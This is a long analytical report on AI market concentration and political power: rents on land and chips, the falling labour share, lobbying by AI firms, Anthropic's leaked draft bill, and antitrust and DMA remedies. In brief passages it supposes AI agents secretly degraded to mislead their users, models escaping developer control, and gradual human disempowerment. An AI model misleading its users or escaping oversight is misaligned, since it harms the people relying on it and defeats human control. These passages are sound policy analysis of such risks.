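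Thompson and Mowshowitz also doubt Trammell and Patel's assumption that humans will control extremely capable AI and that courts will keep enforcing today's property rights. If either part of it proves false, today's shareholders might not keep their wealth.

### When goods are cheap but land is not

Some things remain scarce even if machines can make almost everything else. In September 2026 Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, analysed what happens to the owners of something fixed, such as land, when AI makes other goods cheap. A person might expect land rents to rise because people have more money left over. Song shows that this happens only if people spend less in total on the automated goods:

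total rent = *b* × (*M* − *qX*)

*M* is the total of the economy's other resources, *q* is the price of automated goods and *X* is the quantity people buy, so *qX* is what they spend on them. The number *b* is how much people spend on land for every dollar of resources they use directly rather than turn into automated goods.

If *M* is $1,000, people spend $400 on automated goods and *b* is 0.5, land earns $300 in rent. If AI then halves the price of those goods and people buy 50% more of them, they spend $300 on them and rents rise to $350. If people instead buy three times as many, they spend $600 and rents fall to $200. Food may be closer to the first case and software to the second.

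Chips differ from land because technology can make each chip do more. In Song's simulation, chip owners' rent falls almost to zero if demand for AI has stopped growing, because a fixed stock of chips can meet that demand more easily as technology improves. The rent rises by 36% if computing capacity limits how much AI people can use and they always want more. A data centre's owner therefore keeps earning scarcity rent only while there isn't enough computing to meet demand.

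Spreading land ownership more evenly could increase inequality. Suppose Ann and Ben each divide their spending equally between land and other goods. Ann has 80% of the income from other sources but only 20% of the land, and Ben has the rest, so each can afford to use half of the land. If a reform gives each of them half the land, Ann can afford to use 65% of it. An official therefore needs to know whether the same people own land, chips and shares, which separate figures for each can't show.

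Song derives these results from theory and simulation, assuming competitive prices. A monopolist could keep automated goods expensive, which would change how much people have left to spend on land.

### What the figures show so far

American workers received 52.7% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). By a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income that quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the first year since at least 1929 in which workers received less than half.

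Hourly pay still rose by 0.7% over the year after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7%. Pay therefore rose while the labour share fell, as in the example with an elasticity of 2, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

Part of the longer decline in the labour share comes from how accountants classify income. Noahpinion discusses research on a 1986 tax reform that led more business owners to take their earnings as profit instead of wages. National accounts count that profit as capital income even when the owner earned it by working. Imas told Patel about research that found no fall in the labour share when the accounting method was held constant. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites another study, which found that housing and markups, the amounts by which prices exceed costs, explain much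 of the rise in the capital share. These changes began decades ago, so they are a less convincing explanation for a new low in 2026.

It is also hard to know how much AI has contributed. In June, Imas thought the employment data showed hardly any effect from AI. But AI could lower the labour share without anyone losing a job, if the profits of chip makers and cloud companies grew faster than wages.

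Trammell pointed out to Patel that about half of what Americans pay for computers and electronics still goes to workers somewhere in the supply chain. People designed, built and maintain the machines even in a factory that may look fully automated. An early sign of the world he and Patel describe would be an important product whose entire supply chain paid almost nothing to workers.

In 2023 the richest 1% of Americans held 54% of the public shares that households owned, the next 9% held 39%, the next 40% held 6% and the bottom half held 1%, according to Trammell and Patel. If AI added $1 trillion a year to dividends and households received it in those proportions, the average household in the top 1% would get about $415,000 a year and the average household in the bottom half about $150.

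*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses Federal Reserve data from the third quarter of 2025 to estimate who would own the rents from automation. The top 1% held 50.2%, the next 9% held 37.2% and the bottom half held 1.1%. The paper calculates that each extra dollar of AI wealth would raise consumer spending by about 1.6 cents, which fits Trammell and Patel's expectation that the owners would save most of it.

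Wealth can grow long before income does. Anthropic's founders became multibillionaires soon after the company made a quarterly operating loss, because investors expected large profits later. If the company never earns those profits, much of the new wealth will disappear. Share prices are therefore evidence of what investors expect from AI, while dividends and profits are better evidence of who receives income from it.

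### Telling monopoly rent from an ordinary return

More competition would not help a bookkeeper who lost work to AI sold at cost, so before choosing a remedy, an official has to find out whether AI's owners are earning an ordinary return on their investment, a scarcity rent that anyone with the same asset could earn, or a monopoly rent.

| What to check | Ordinary return | Scarcity rent | Monopoly rent |
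|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings after depreciation, research and risk | Close to the cost of finance | Higher | Higher |
| Who receives them | Most competent owners | Every owner of the scarce asset | One firm or a few |
| Is capacity in full use? | Usually | Yes | The owner may hold some back |
| What new supply does | Little change | Returns fall | Returns fall, so the owner tries to prevent it |

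A developer might own $100 billion of data centres that lose 25% of their value a year. If its investors want a 5% annual return, it needs $30 billion a year to cover both. If it earns $45 billion before these costs, the $15 billion left over may not be rent, because the company may also have spent $60 billion on research that its accounts don't list as an asset. If the research loses value at the same rate and investors want the same return on it, the company needs another $18 billion a year. That is more than the $15 billion left over, so there is no rent.

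Rising prices for renting chips look more like a result of scarcity than of market power, since many companies compete to rent them out. Patel said in June that an Nvidia H100 chip cost more to rent than three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out. Market power may explain more of Nvidia's profits from selling chips, because it has much less competition. If rental prices fall as new data centres open but Nvidia's margins stay high, that would be evidence that those margins come from market power rather than scarcity.

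Economists can attempt the same separation for a whole country. In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020), Simcha Barkai estimated how much American companies needed to pay investors for the capital they used, and treated what remained after that and wages as pure profit. He found that the shares going to labour and to capital both fell over about three decades, while the pure-profit share rose. If machines had simply replaced workers, the ordinary return to capital should have taken a larger share. The same calculation for the AI boom would have to include the developers' spending on research, or it would count the return on that research as monopoly profit.

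## Judging the political consequences

A company can earn large monopoly profits and still have little influence over its government. Ownership of AI could become political power in three ways. The owners could threaten to withdraw a service that a country depends on. They could use their money and position to shape the rules. Or the public could lose influence because the people in charge no longer need its work, taxes or military service. This third outcome could happen even if many companies sold AI cheaply.

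### Threatening to withdraw AI

In Carvalho's scenario, a government wants faster growth and fears falling behind China, so it exempts AI developers from rules on land, energy and data. It then helps pay for their computing, limits competition between them and protects their models from theft. The developers gradually merge with the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and their contractors. Cheap finance and lighter regulation also help them buy companies in energy, chip making and other industries, until they control a large part of the economy.

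Once other countries rely on the same AI for much of their work, cutting one of them off would resemble a general strike called by the owners. The developers could also punish a single company or person, openly or in secret. Carvalho notes that they could supply an AI agent that worked badly or misled its user, who would find this hard to detect and harder to prove.

Carvalho called this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. The threat would be empty if any country could develop and run highly capable AI cheaply, and he thought DeepSeek's R1 had made that more likely. But he also thought the threat could remain if advanced uses of AI still needed huge amounts of computing, or if a government restricted cheap models on security grounds, which would protect the leading companies from competition.

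A threat to withdraw a service works only if the customer would rather give in than lose it. Suppose a developer threatens to withdraw its AI unless a country drops a one-off tax of $1 billion. Losing the AI would cost the country $500 million a month, and finding a replacement would take six months. Refusing would therefore cost $3 billion, so the country would have good reason to give in. If it had a tested substitute that it could start using in two weeks, it would lose about $250 million and could refuse.

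The developer must also be willing to carry out the threat. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If a company of that size earned a 60% margin, and a withdrawal scared away 5% of its business elsewhere for a year, it would lose about $2 billion of profit to avoid a $1 billion tax. Secretly giving one customer worse service would be much less likely to scare away the others.

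Customers also look for alternatives once they see a supplier use its leverage. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 but about 19% in 2024, according to the European Commission. Europe replaced most of the gas, but households and factories paid very high prices during the switch. A country that waits for the first threat before looking for another AI supplier could also pay very high prices while it switches.

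If a company threatened its own government, the government would have stronger powers to use against it. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the American president can make companies put defence orders first. Courts limit such powers, as when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952. Still, the US government had the stronger position in both of its disputes with Anthropic in 2026.

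The US government's strength doesn't protect foreign customers, because Washington can order American developers to cut them off. In Carvalho's scenario, the developers' own wishes matter less and less.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* lists four conditions that are most dangerous in combination: people need the service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions, and have no effective way to challenge those decisions. Foreign users of Fable 5 had little information about the June order and little chance of challenging it, but most could use another model, which limited the harm.

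### Shaping the rules

*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) describes a loop in which companies use money to gain political power, then use that power to make more money. Zingales calls it the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence.

Market power strengthens this loop. It makes political influence easier to get, partly because an official is more likely to count on a future job at a company that will clearly still exist in ten years. It also makes influence more necessary, because politicians have more reason to tax or break up a company with large, secure profits.

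Suppose a new rule would give one dominant company $1 billion a year and cost each of 100 million customers $15. The customers would lose $1.5 billion in total, more than the company would gain. But the company would spend $20 million on lobbying for the rule, while hardly any customer would give up an afternoon to save $15. If 50 competing companies shared the gain, each would get only $20 million and would rather let the others pay for the lobbying.

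Zingales's most extreme example is the East India Company. It received a 15-year monopoly in 1600 and kept at least part of it for 233 years by bribing politicians, lending to the British Treasury and buying into a rival. But he also describes how the United States weakened a similar loop between corporate money and political power. A 1907 law banned companies from giving money directly to federal candidates, and later reforms strengthened competition law and broke up some of the largest financial groups.

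How far the loop goes depends on whether courts, prosecutors and the press are independent, how candidates pay for their campaigns, and what voters will tolerate. Zingales doesn't want business to stay out of politics altogether, because other organised groups also lobby and a government that no company could resist might seize what it wanted.

Lobbying budgets are a poor measure of a company's influence. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or about 0.02% of its revenue. Zingales suggests that large companies can win without spending much because the public is badly organised, and that officials may anticipate what a powerful company wants without receiving any money. He therefore recommends looking at results. For example, the FTC dropped its search case against Google even though its staff had concluded that Google had broken the law. Staff of Google and related organisations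 visited the White House 427 times between January 2009 and October 2015. Zingales asks whether those visits mattered, but he has no proof that they did.

AI companies also spend little on lobbying relative to their size. Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Anthropic's spending was roughly four times what it had been the year before.

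Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single national policy on AI instead of separate state laws, announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums total $210 million, but they are amounts raised or planned, so the final spending may differ.

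Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Spending like this can influence other politicians whether or not the target wins, because legislators considering a similar law now know that sponsoring it could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising.

The political spending also shows that AI companies disagree with one another. OpenAI's president helped fund one side of a campaign, and Anthropic funded the other. Zingales argues that concentration removes this kind of conflict, because fewer companies means fewer opposing interests. The industry's divisions give voters some protection on whether to regulate AI safety, but none on questions where all the developers want the same thing, as they might if Congress proposed a special tax on AI profits.

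### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic's own proposals became controversial on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

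Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Independent evaluators would check the developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The developers could pay the evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result.

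Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that the draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that a court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on sale.

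Hashim thought some parts were better than the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security and on AI that automates AI research. He also thought Anthropic was probably motivated by the government's treatment of it that year, which had given it good reason to want protection from officials. A rule requiring Commerce to go to court might have prevented a sudden shutdown like the one in June, but it would also have delayed stopping a model that really was dangerous.

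Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws, calling its wording "not precise enough". In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said some congressional offices had asked for the text, but he hadn't read it and his team had gone further than intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

This episode is good evidence that a developer can get its own wording to lawmakers, but weaker evidence of Zingales's full loop. The provisions critics attacked would have protected all frontier developers from the government, without obviously keeping new competitors out. Public criticism also made Anthropic retreat within days. But a leak made that criticism possible, and officials can't count on seeing every draft a company circulates.

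AIER, a free-market research institute, argues that Zingales overlooks the opposite danger, that a government effectively takes control of private companies. The events of June make this a serious objection in AI. A close relationship between a developer and the government may mean that the developer has captured its regulator or that the government is directing the developer. An official can tell which by looking at who gives way when the two disagree.

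### When the powerful no longer need the public

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people partly because they profit from doing so and partly because they fear losing power to them. Schools and hospitals make people more productive, which brings in more tax. Good pay and conditions attract the workers a company needs. If AI did the work instead, much of this incentive would disappear.

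Suppose a government spends $10,000 on a child's education, which raises that child's lifetime earnings by $50,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $15,000 and gains $5,000. If AI can do nearly every job and the same education raises earnings by only $5,000, the government gets back $1,500 and loses $8,500. It may still pay for the education because voters demand it or because it values education for its own sake.

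Military technology can change this balance too. Drago and Laine cite research on the ancient world suggesting that scarce, expensive bronze weapons gave power to a small elite who fought from chariots. Iron was much more plentiful, so rulers could arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power became less concentrated. An army of autonomous weapons could reverse that change by making a ruler less dependent on soldiers who might refuse an order.

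AI may also make protest easier to suppress. Carvalho cites a study finding that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases helped prevent further unrest. He argues that European elites shared power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared riots and strikes. Strikes do not threaten owners whose machines do the work, and surveillance makes riots less likely to succeed.

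Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but theirs doesn't depend on a selfish elite. They argue that economies, governments and culture have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to take part. As AI takes over more of that work, each of these systems can drift away from what people want and cause the others to drift further. For example, a government that relies on AI companies for revenue may pass laws that suit them, which makes the economy even less dependent on workers. Even the owners of the AI might eventually lose control.

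### Evidence from oil-rich countries

Some countries already get much of their income from sources other than their people's work. Drago and Laine named the problem after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to grow more slowly and be governed worse than others. Most people in the Democratic Republic of Congo are extremely poor, for example, even though the country has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion.

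Oil doesn't always have this effect, even in autocracies. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had rulers who had held power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still at 109 per thousand in 2010. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think the difference depends on whether rulers face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's rulers faced one, and they spent heavily on public services.

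Researchers disagree about whether oil causes bad government. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. But bad government could instead cause dependence on oil. A corrupt government may drive away every industry except oil, which can't leave, and the country will then look as if oil had corrupted it.

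To deal with this problem, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using records going back as far as 1800. In 2011 they reported that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil had begun to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. Before then, much of the oil money had not reached the rulers.

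Norway is the standard example of a country that avoided the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway was a stable democracy with a capable, mostly honest civil service before it found oil. Consistent with this, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine also cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic avoided the harm.

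The United States and Europe would therefore start from a better position than most oil states did. In other ways, AI could be worse than oil. Oil gave Norway's government another source of money, but the government still benefited from educating Norwegians, who could work as nurses and engineers. AI that replaced workers would remove that benefit. Oil also runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its army and offices.

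The income from AI also goes to private companies rather than to the state. If Andersen and Ross are right, this could matter a great deal. A government would have to tax the companies to live off that income, and Carvalho expects the companies to demand a say in how the government spends the money. A democratic government that could tax them without giving them that say might end up more like Norway.

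### Whether votes are enough

Pensioners are the best evidence against the intelligence curse. Most no longer work and none will fight in a war, but Social Security and Medicare, the main American programmes for older people, take up more than a third of federal spending. Politicians protect these programmes because older people vote. If everyone lived as pensioners do now, elections might protect everyone equally well.

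But pensioners live among workers who support them and expect to retire one day. They also depend on soldiers, police and officials to respect election results. Drago and Laine accept that votes give the public power, and they think democracy is probably necessary for avoiding the curse. They worry, though, that the people who control the money and the weapons would have less reason to accept defeat.

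In *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy*, Kenworthy considers the prediction that capitalists frustrated by taxes and regulation will turn against democracy, and finds that history doesn't support it. This is a good reason not to assume that rich people in general will oppose democracy. But capitalists have needed workers in every case so far, so the record can't show what they would do if they no longer needed them.

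### What AI leaders say about their own power

Some of the warnings come from people who would gain from concentration. In January 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, quotes his warning that people are about to receive "almost unimaginable power" without knowing whether their institutions can handle it. Amodei expected personal fortunes "well into the trillions", which would give their owners great political influence. He argued that democracy depends on the economy needing the whole population. He also included AI companies among those that might misuse AI to seize power.

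A month later, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power the industry had gained "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). According to the essay on the blog *soup of numbers and operations*, people leading the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power".

So far, Anthropic's founders have promised to do more about their wealth than about their power. They pledged to give most of their money away, but they took a majority of the general vote when the company went public. The trust still elects most of the board. The founders may believe that outside shareholders would use the votes worse. But anyone who holds power can say that, so the intentions of particular owners are weak protection for the public.

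*All Watched Over*, which an AI safety researcher wrote after a discussion with Sam Altman, similarly argues that the United States has lasted 250 years because of checks and balances, not because its presidents were all saints. The researcher fears that concentrated power could be the "default path" for AI, since larger and more expensive systems keep winning, but thinks that voters, institutions and legislators can still choose a different one.

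### Warning signs

| Danger | Sign that it is growing | Sign that it is under control |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | An essential service has no tested substitute, and someone can cut it off without giving reasons | The service has practised switching, and a court can review a cut-off quickly |
| Influence over rules | New laws burden small developers more than large ones; agencies drop cases that their staff recommended | Companies lobby against each other; regulators win cases against the largest |
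| Loss of mutual dependence | Revenue from AI companies rises while spending on schools and health falls | AI revenue pays for services that voters can defend at elections |

An official can test the first danger by asking an agency to run for a day without its main AI supplier. Repeating this test regularly would also show whether the substitute was falling behind the main model.

To judge a company's influence over rules, an official should compare what the company asked for with what the final law contains. One match is weak evidence of undue influence, since companies sometimes support good laws. A long series of laws that help the same few companies, despite opposition from their competitors and customers, is much stronger evidence. Recording where officials work after leaving government also helps. Few employers need people who can evaluate frontier models, so the officials who check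 an AI developer may hope to work for it later.

The third danger would probably develop slowly enough to show up in public accounts. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. The American federal government still gets more than four fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, although part of the income tax falls on investments. It therefore still depends heavily on people who work, even though the labour share has fallen to a record low.

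A government's reliance on a few companies for much of its revenue is not, by itself, cause for alarm. Ireland gets more than a quarter of its tax revenue from corporation tax, and a handful of American multinationals pay much of that. It is still a democracy and spends heavily on schools and health, partly because those companies employ people there and the rest of the economy needs educated workers. The case for alarm would be much stronger if a government's revenue from AI kept growing while it cut education, made it harder for its opponents to win elections, and replaced soldiers and police with machines that only a few people could command.

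## Choosing measures that limit market power

A government that doesn't want to depend on a handful of AI companies can choose from many measures, but each addresses only part of the problem. Blocking a merger keeps an independent supplier in the market but doesn't require it to sell to anyone. A duty to sell does little for customers if the supplier can charge whatever it likes. The times in the table are rough estimates from past cases.

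| Measure | What it changes | Main cost | Speed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | The number of independent suppliers | Some useful deals don't happen | Months to a year | Companies license technology and hire staff instead of merging |
| Duty to deal | Whether an owner can refuse a customer | Less reason to invest | Six months for an urgent order, ten years for a full case | The owner sets a price nobody can afford |
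| Gatekeeper regulation | The conditions large platforms can set | Compliance, delayed products | One to two years per service | The list of services omits new products |
| Non-discrimination | Whether an owner can favour some customers | Monitoring, fewer discounts | Years, if it needs a new law | Hidden differences in quality |
| Separation of business lines | The owner's reason to favour its own products | Lost savings from integration | Years | Disputes over where a model ends and an application begins |
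| Interoperability | The cost of leaving a supplier | Engineering and security work | One to three years | Standards that are narrow or out of date |
| Public AI | Customers' alternatives | Public money every year | Two years or more | The public model falls behind |
| Open-weight release | Customers' alternatives | Nobody can recall a dangerous model | Immediate | Developers stop publishing their best models |

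### Mergers, and deals that avoid being mergers

Merger control can prevent further concentration, but it can't make an already concentrated market competitive. Its biggest current test in AI is Nvidia's September 2026 agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for $12.9 billion. *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* (Cirrone, 2026) describes the purchase as a bet on open-source AI as Nvidia faces growing competition from its own major customers.

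The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

The deal would hardly raise the HHI in any market, because Nvidia mainly sells chips and Hugging Face hosts models. The danger is that Nvidia would use the site to make its own chips more attractive, for example by giving worse support to models running on AMD chips. Nvidia had sales of more than $200 billion in the year to January 2026 and kept roughly 70% of that after production costs. Even if such favouritism destroyed all of Hugging Face's revenue, about $150 million a year, Nvidia could make up the loss by selling about 0.1% more chips.

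Developers could respond by leaving, since they can easily copy a model to another site and publish in several places at once. Hugging Face's tools for loading and running models are harder to replace because many developers build on them. The risk from the deal therefore depends on whether those developers would notice worse support for other chips, and how quickly they could move.

Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open and to support other companies' chips. An authority can turn such a promise into a binding condition, but someone then has to check compliance for years. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 with conditions, and in September 2025 its regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken them. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, so it's hard to tell how much Nvidia's conduct influenced it.

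It is uncertain whether the EU can review Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face. American rules require companies to notify the authorities of deals priced above a basic threshold of a little over $130 million, which this deal far exceeds. The EU's thresholds are based on sales instead. At least two of the companies must normally each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*), and Hugging Face's total revenue is only about $150 million. An alternative test with a €100 million threshold probably wouldn't cover the deal either, unless most of that revenue came from the EU. Nvidia is paying 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue, which suggests that sales are a poor measure of the company's importance.

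A national authority can sometimes refer a deal to the European Commission even if it falls below the EU's thresholds for merger review. Italy has the power to call in such deals. It used that power on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software manages AI chips, and referred the case to the Commission, which approved the purchase in December 2024.

Nvidia challenged the referral anyway. It objects to Italy's "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers", according to the summary of its pleas on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Nvidia relies on a September 2024 judgment that limited referrals from countries with no power to review a deal themselves. *Catch me if you can*, an analysis by the law firm Weil, describes how the Commission turned to national call-in powers after that judgment. A ruling on Nvidia's challenge is due in December 2026.

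If Nvidia wins, the EU may need another way to review such deals. Germany can review some deals worth more than €400 million even when the target's sales are small, as long as the target does substantial business there. Germany could then refer the Hugging Face deal to the EU without using a discretionary power.

A company can also gain many of the benefits of a merger without one. Nvidia licensed technology from the chip company Groq in a $20 billion deal and hired its top executives. Stan notes that the Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review. Governments could bring such deals under merger review by treating a licence as a purchase when the licensee also hires the people who run the business.

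### When a company has to sell to a rival

In the 1912 case about the St. Louis bridges, the Supreme Court ordered the association that owned them to let other railways join it or use the bridges on reasonable terms, and threatened to dissolve the association if the owners failed to agree. Lower courts later developed the ruling into the essential facilities doctrine.

The best-known version comes from *MCI v. AT&T*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1983. MCI sold long-distance calls but needed AT&T's local lines to reach customers. Under the court's test, a rival has to prove four things:

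1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. The rival can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the rival its use.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

Suppose an AI developer launches a tool for lawyers and cuts off a legal-software company that had been using its frontier model. The company could easily prove the refusal. It could probably also prove that the developer is able to supply it, because the developer already sells to thousands of customers through the same API. The developer might cite a computing shortage or a security risk, and the court would have to check that claim.

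The legal-software company would have much more trouble proving that the developer is a monopolist and that the company can't duplicate the model. It can't afford to train a frontier model, but a court would also ask whether it could use someone else's. Windsurf would probably have lost such a case because it could still offer Gemini and its own models after Anthropic restricted its access to Claude. The legal-software company would have a much better case if just one model could do the work reliably.

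Even then, the Supreme Court might not help. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it said it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to accept or reject it. The Court worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and turn judges into "central planners" who set prices and conditions. It also considered the doctrine unnecessary where a regulator can already order access, as telephone regulators could. That last objection is weaker for AI, because no American regulator has a general power to order access to models.

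American courts are more willing to intervene when a monopolist ends a profitable arrangement. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas lost an antitrust suit after it stopped offering a joint ticket with the fourth. This precedent might help the legal-software company, but it also gives developers a reason never to sell to potential rivals. Price is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in *linkLine* (2009) that a company with no duty to deal with its rivals doesn't have to leave them a profitable margin.

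A lawsuit may also come too late, because the most popular AI models change within months and an antitrust case can take years. MCI sued AT&T in 1974, and a jury set its final damages in 1985.

A rival has a better chance of gaining access under European law. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company may have to give an app access to a platform the company built for others to use, even if the app could survive without that access. An API is arguably such a platform, although the ruling didn't concern AI models.

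European authorities can also act before a case ends. On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival chatbots for free until the investigation ended, according to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The order came six months after the Commission opened the case, which is fast for competition law, but a small chatbot company could run out of money in that time.

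### The EU's rules for gatekeepers

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for companies that the Commission designates as gatekeepers. This legal label is narrower than the ordinary meaning, because it applies only to listed types of service, including search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants. To qualify, a company must have a significant impact on the EU's market, provide an important gateway between businesses and users, and hold an entrenched and durable position. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, lists the numbers that normally trigger designation:

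- The company has annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year.
- The service has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- It has kept up those user numbers for three years.

The Commission can also designate a company that falls below these thresholds, after a market investigation into factors such as its size, switching costs and how many layers of the industry it operates in. It did this on 8 December 2026 when it designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the first cloud services under the DMA. Cloud companies had avoided designation because they sell mostly through business contracts, which make individual users hard to count.

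Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, so the Commission can enforce the new duties from June 2027. Their designation as gatekeepers doesn't mean either company has broken the law. Amazon plans to challenge the designation in court, while Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud, as Faisal reported in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (2026). A court challenge doesn't normally suspend the duties.

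The DMA forbids gatekeepers to use business customers' non-public data to compete with those customers. This ban could be especially useful in AI, because Amazon and Microsoft run the software of many companies that also compete with them. Gatekeepers also can't rank their own products above others' or stop users from switching between applications, and they must let users transfer their data continuously. The Commission can fine gatekeepers up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

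Few of the duties in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) were written with cloud computing in mind, and the European Commission is still investigating whether they suit it. For example, the duty to make products work with competitors' products doesn't apply to cloud services. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the Commission was considering extending this duty to them so that customers could more easily use several clouds at once (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations*).

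The DMA only partly covers AI assistants. If a gatekeeper builds an assistant into a designated service, such as Google's search engine, the rules for that service apply. BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026) reports that the Commission has also ordered Google to give other companies' AI agents broader access to Android by July 2027. But a company that sells only a standalone assistant escapes designation unless its product fits an existing category. The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research centre often sceptical of antitrust intervention, points out that this is true however large the company becomes.

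In its April 2026 *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*, the European Commission decided against revising the Digital Markets Act but promised to assess whether some AI services count as virtual assistants. It had designated no virtual assistants under the Act at that point.

ChatGPT is the most obvious candidate for gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated it as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments and independent audits but doesn't make OpenAI deal fairly with competitors. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the DMA's threshold. But OpenAI launched that function only in late 2024, so it can't yet have exceeded the threshold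 for three full years. The Commission would probably need another market investigation to designate it as a gatekeeper sooner.

Slow measures work best in the parts of the supply chain where leaders rarely change. The cloud investigation took just over a year, and compliance will take another six months. That is too slow to address a particular model's lead, but AWS and Azure have led the cloud market for nearly two decades.

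### Equal treatment and separate businesses

Rules against favouring one's own products are much older than the DMA. American governments have long applied them to railways, telephone networks and power companies. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for using similar rules in AI. These include non-discrimination rules, which make a supplier serve similar customers on similar terms, and separation rules, which keep it out of businesses where it would compete with its customers. Korinek and Vipra also draw on utility regulation in discussing how to govern a concentrated AI market.

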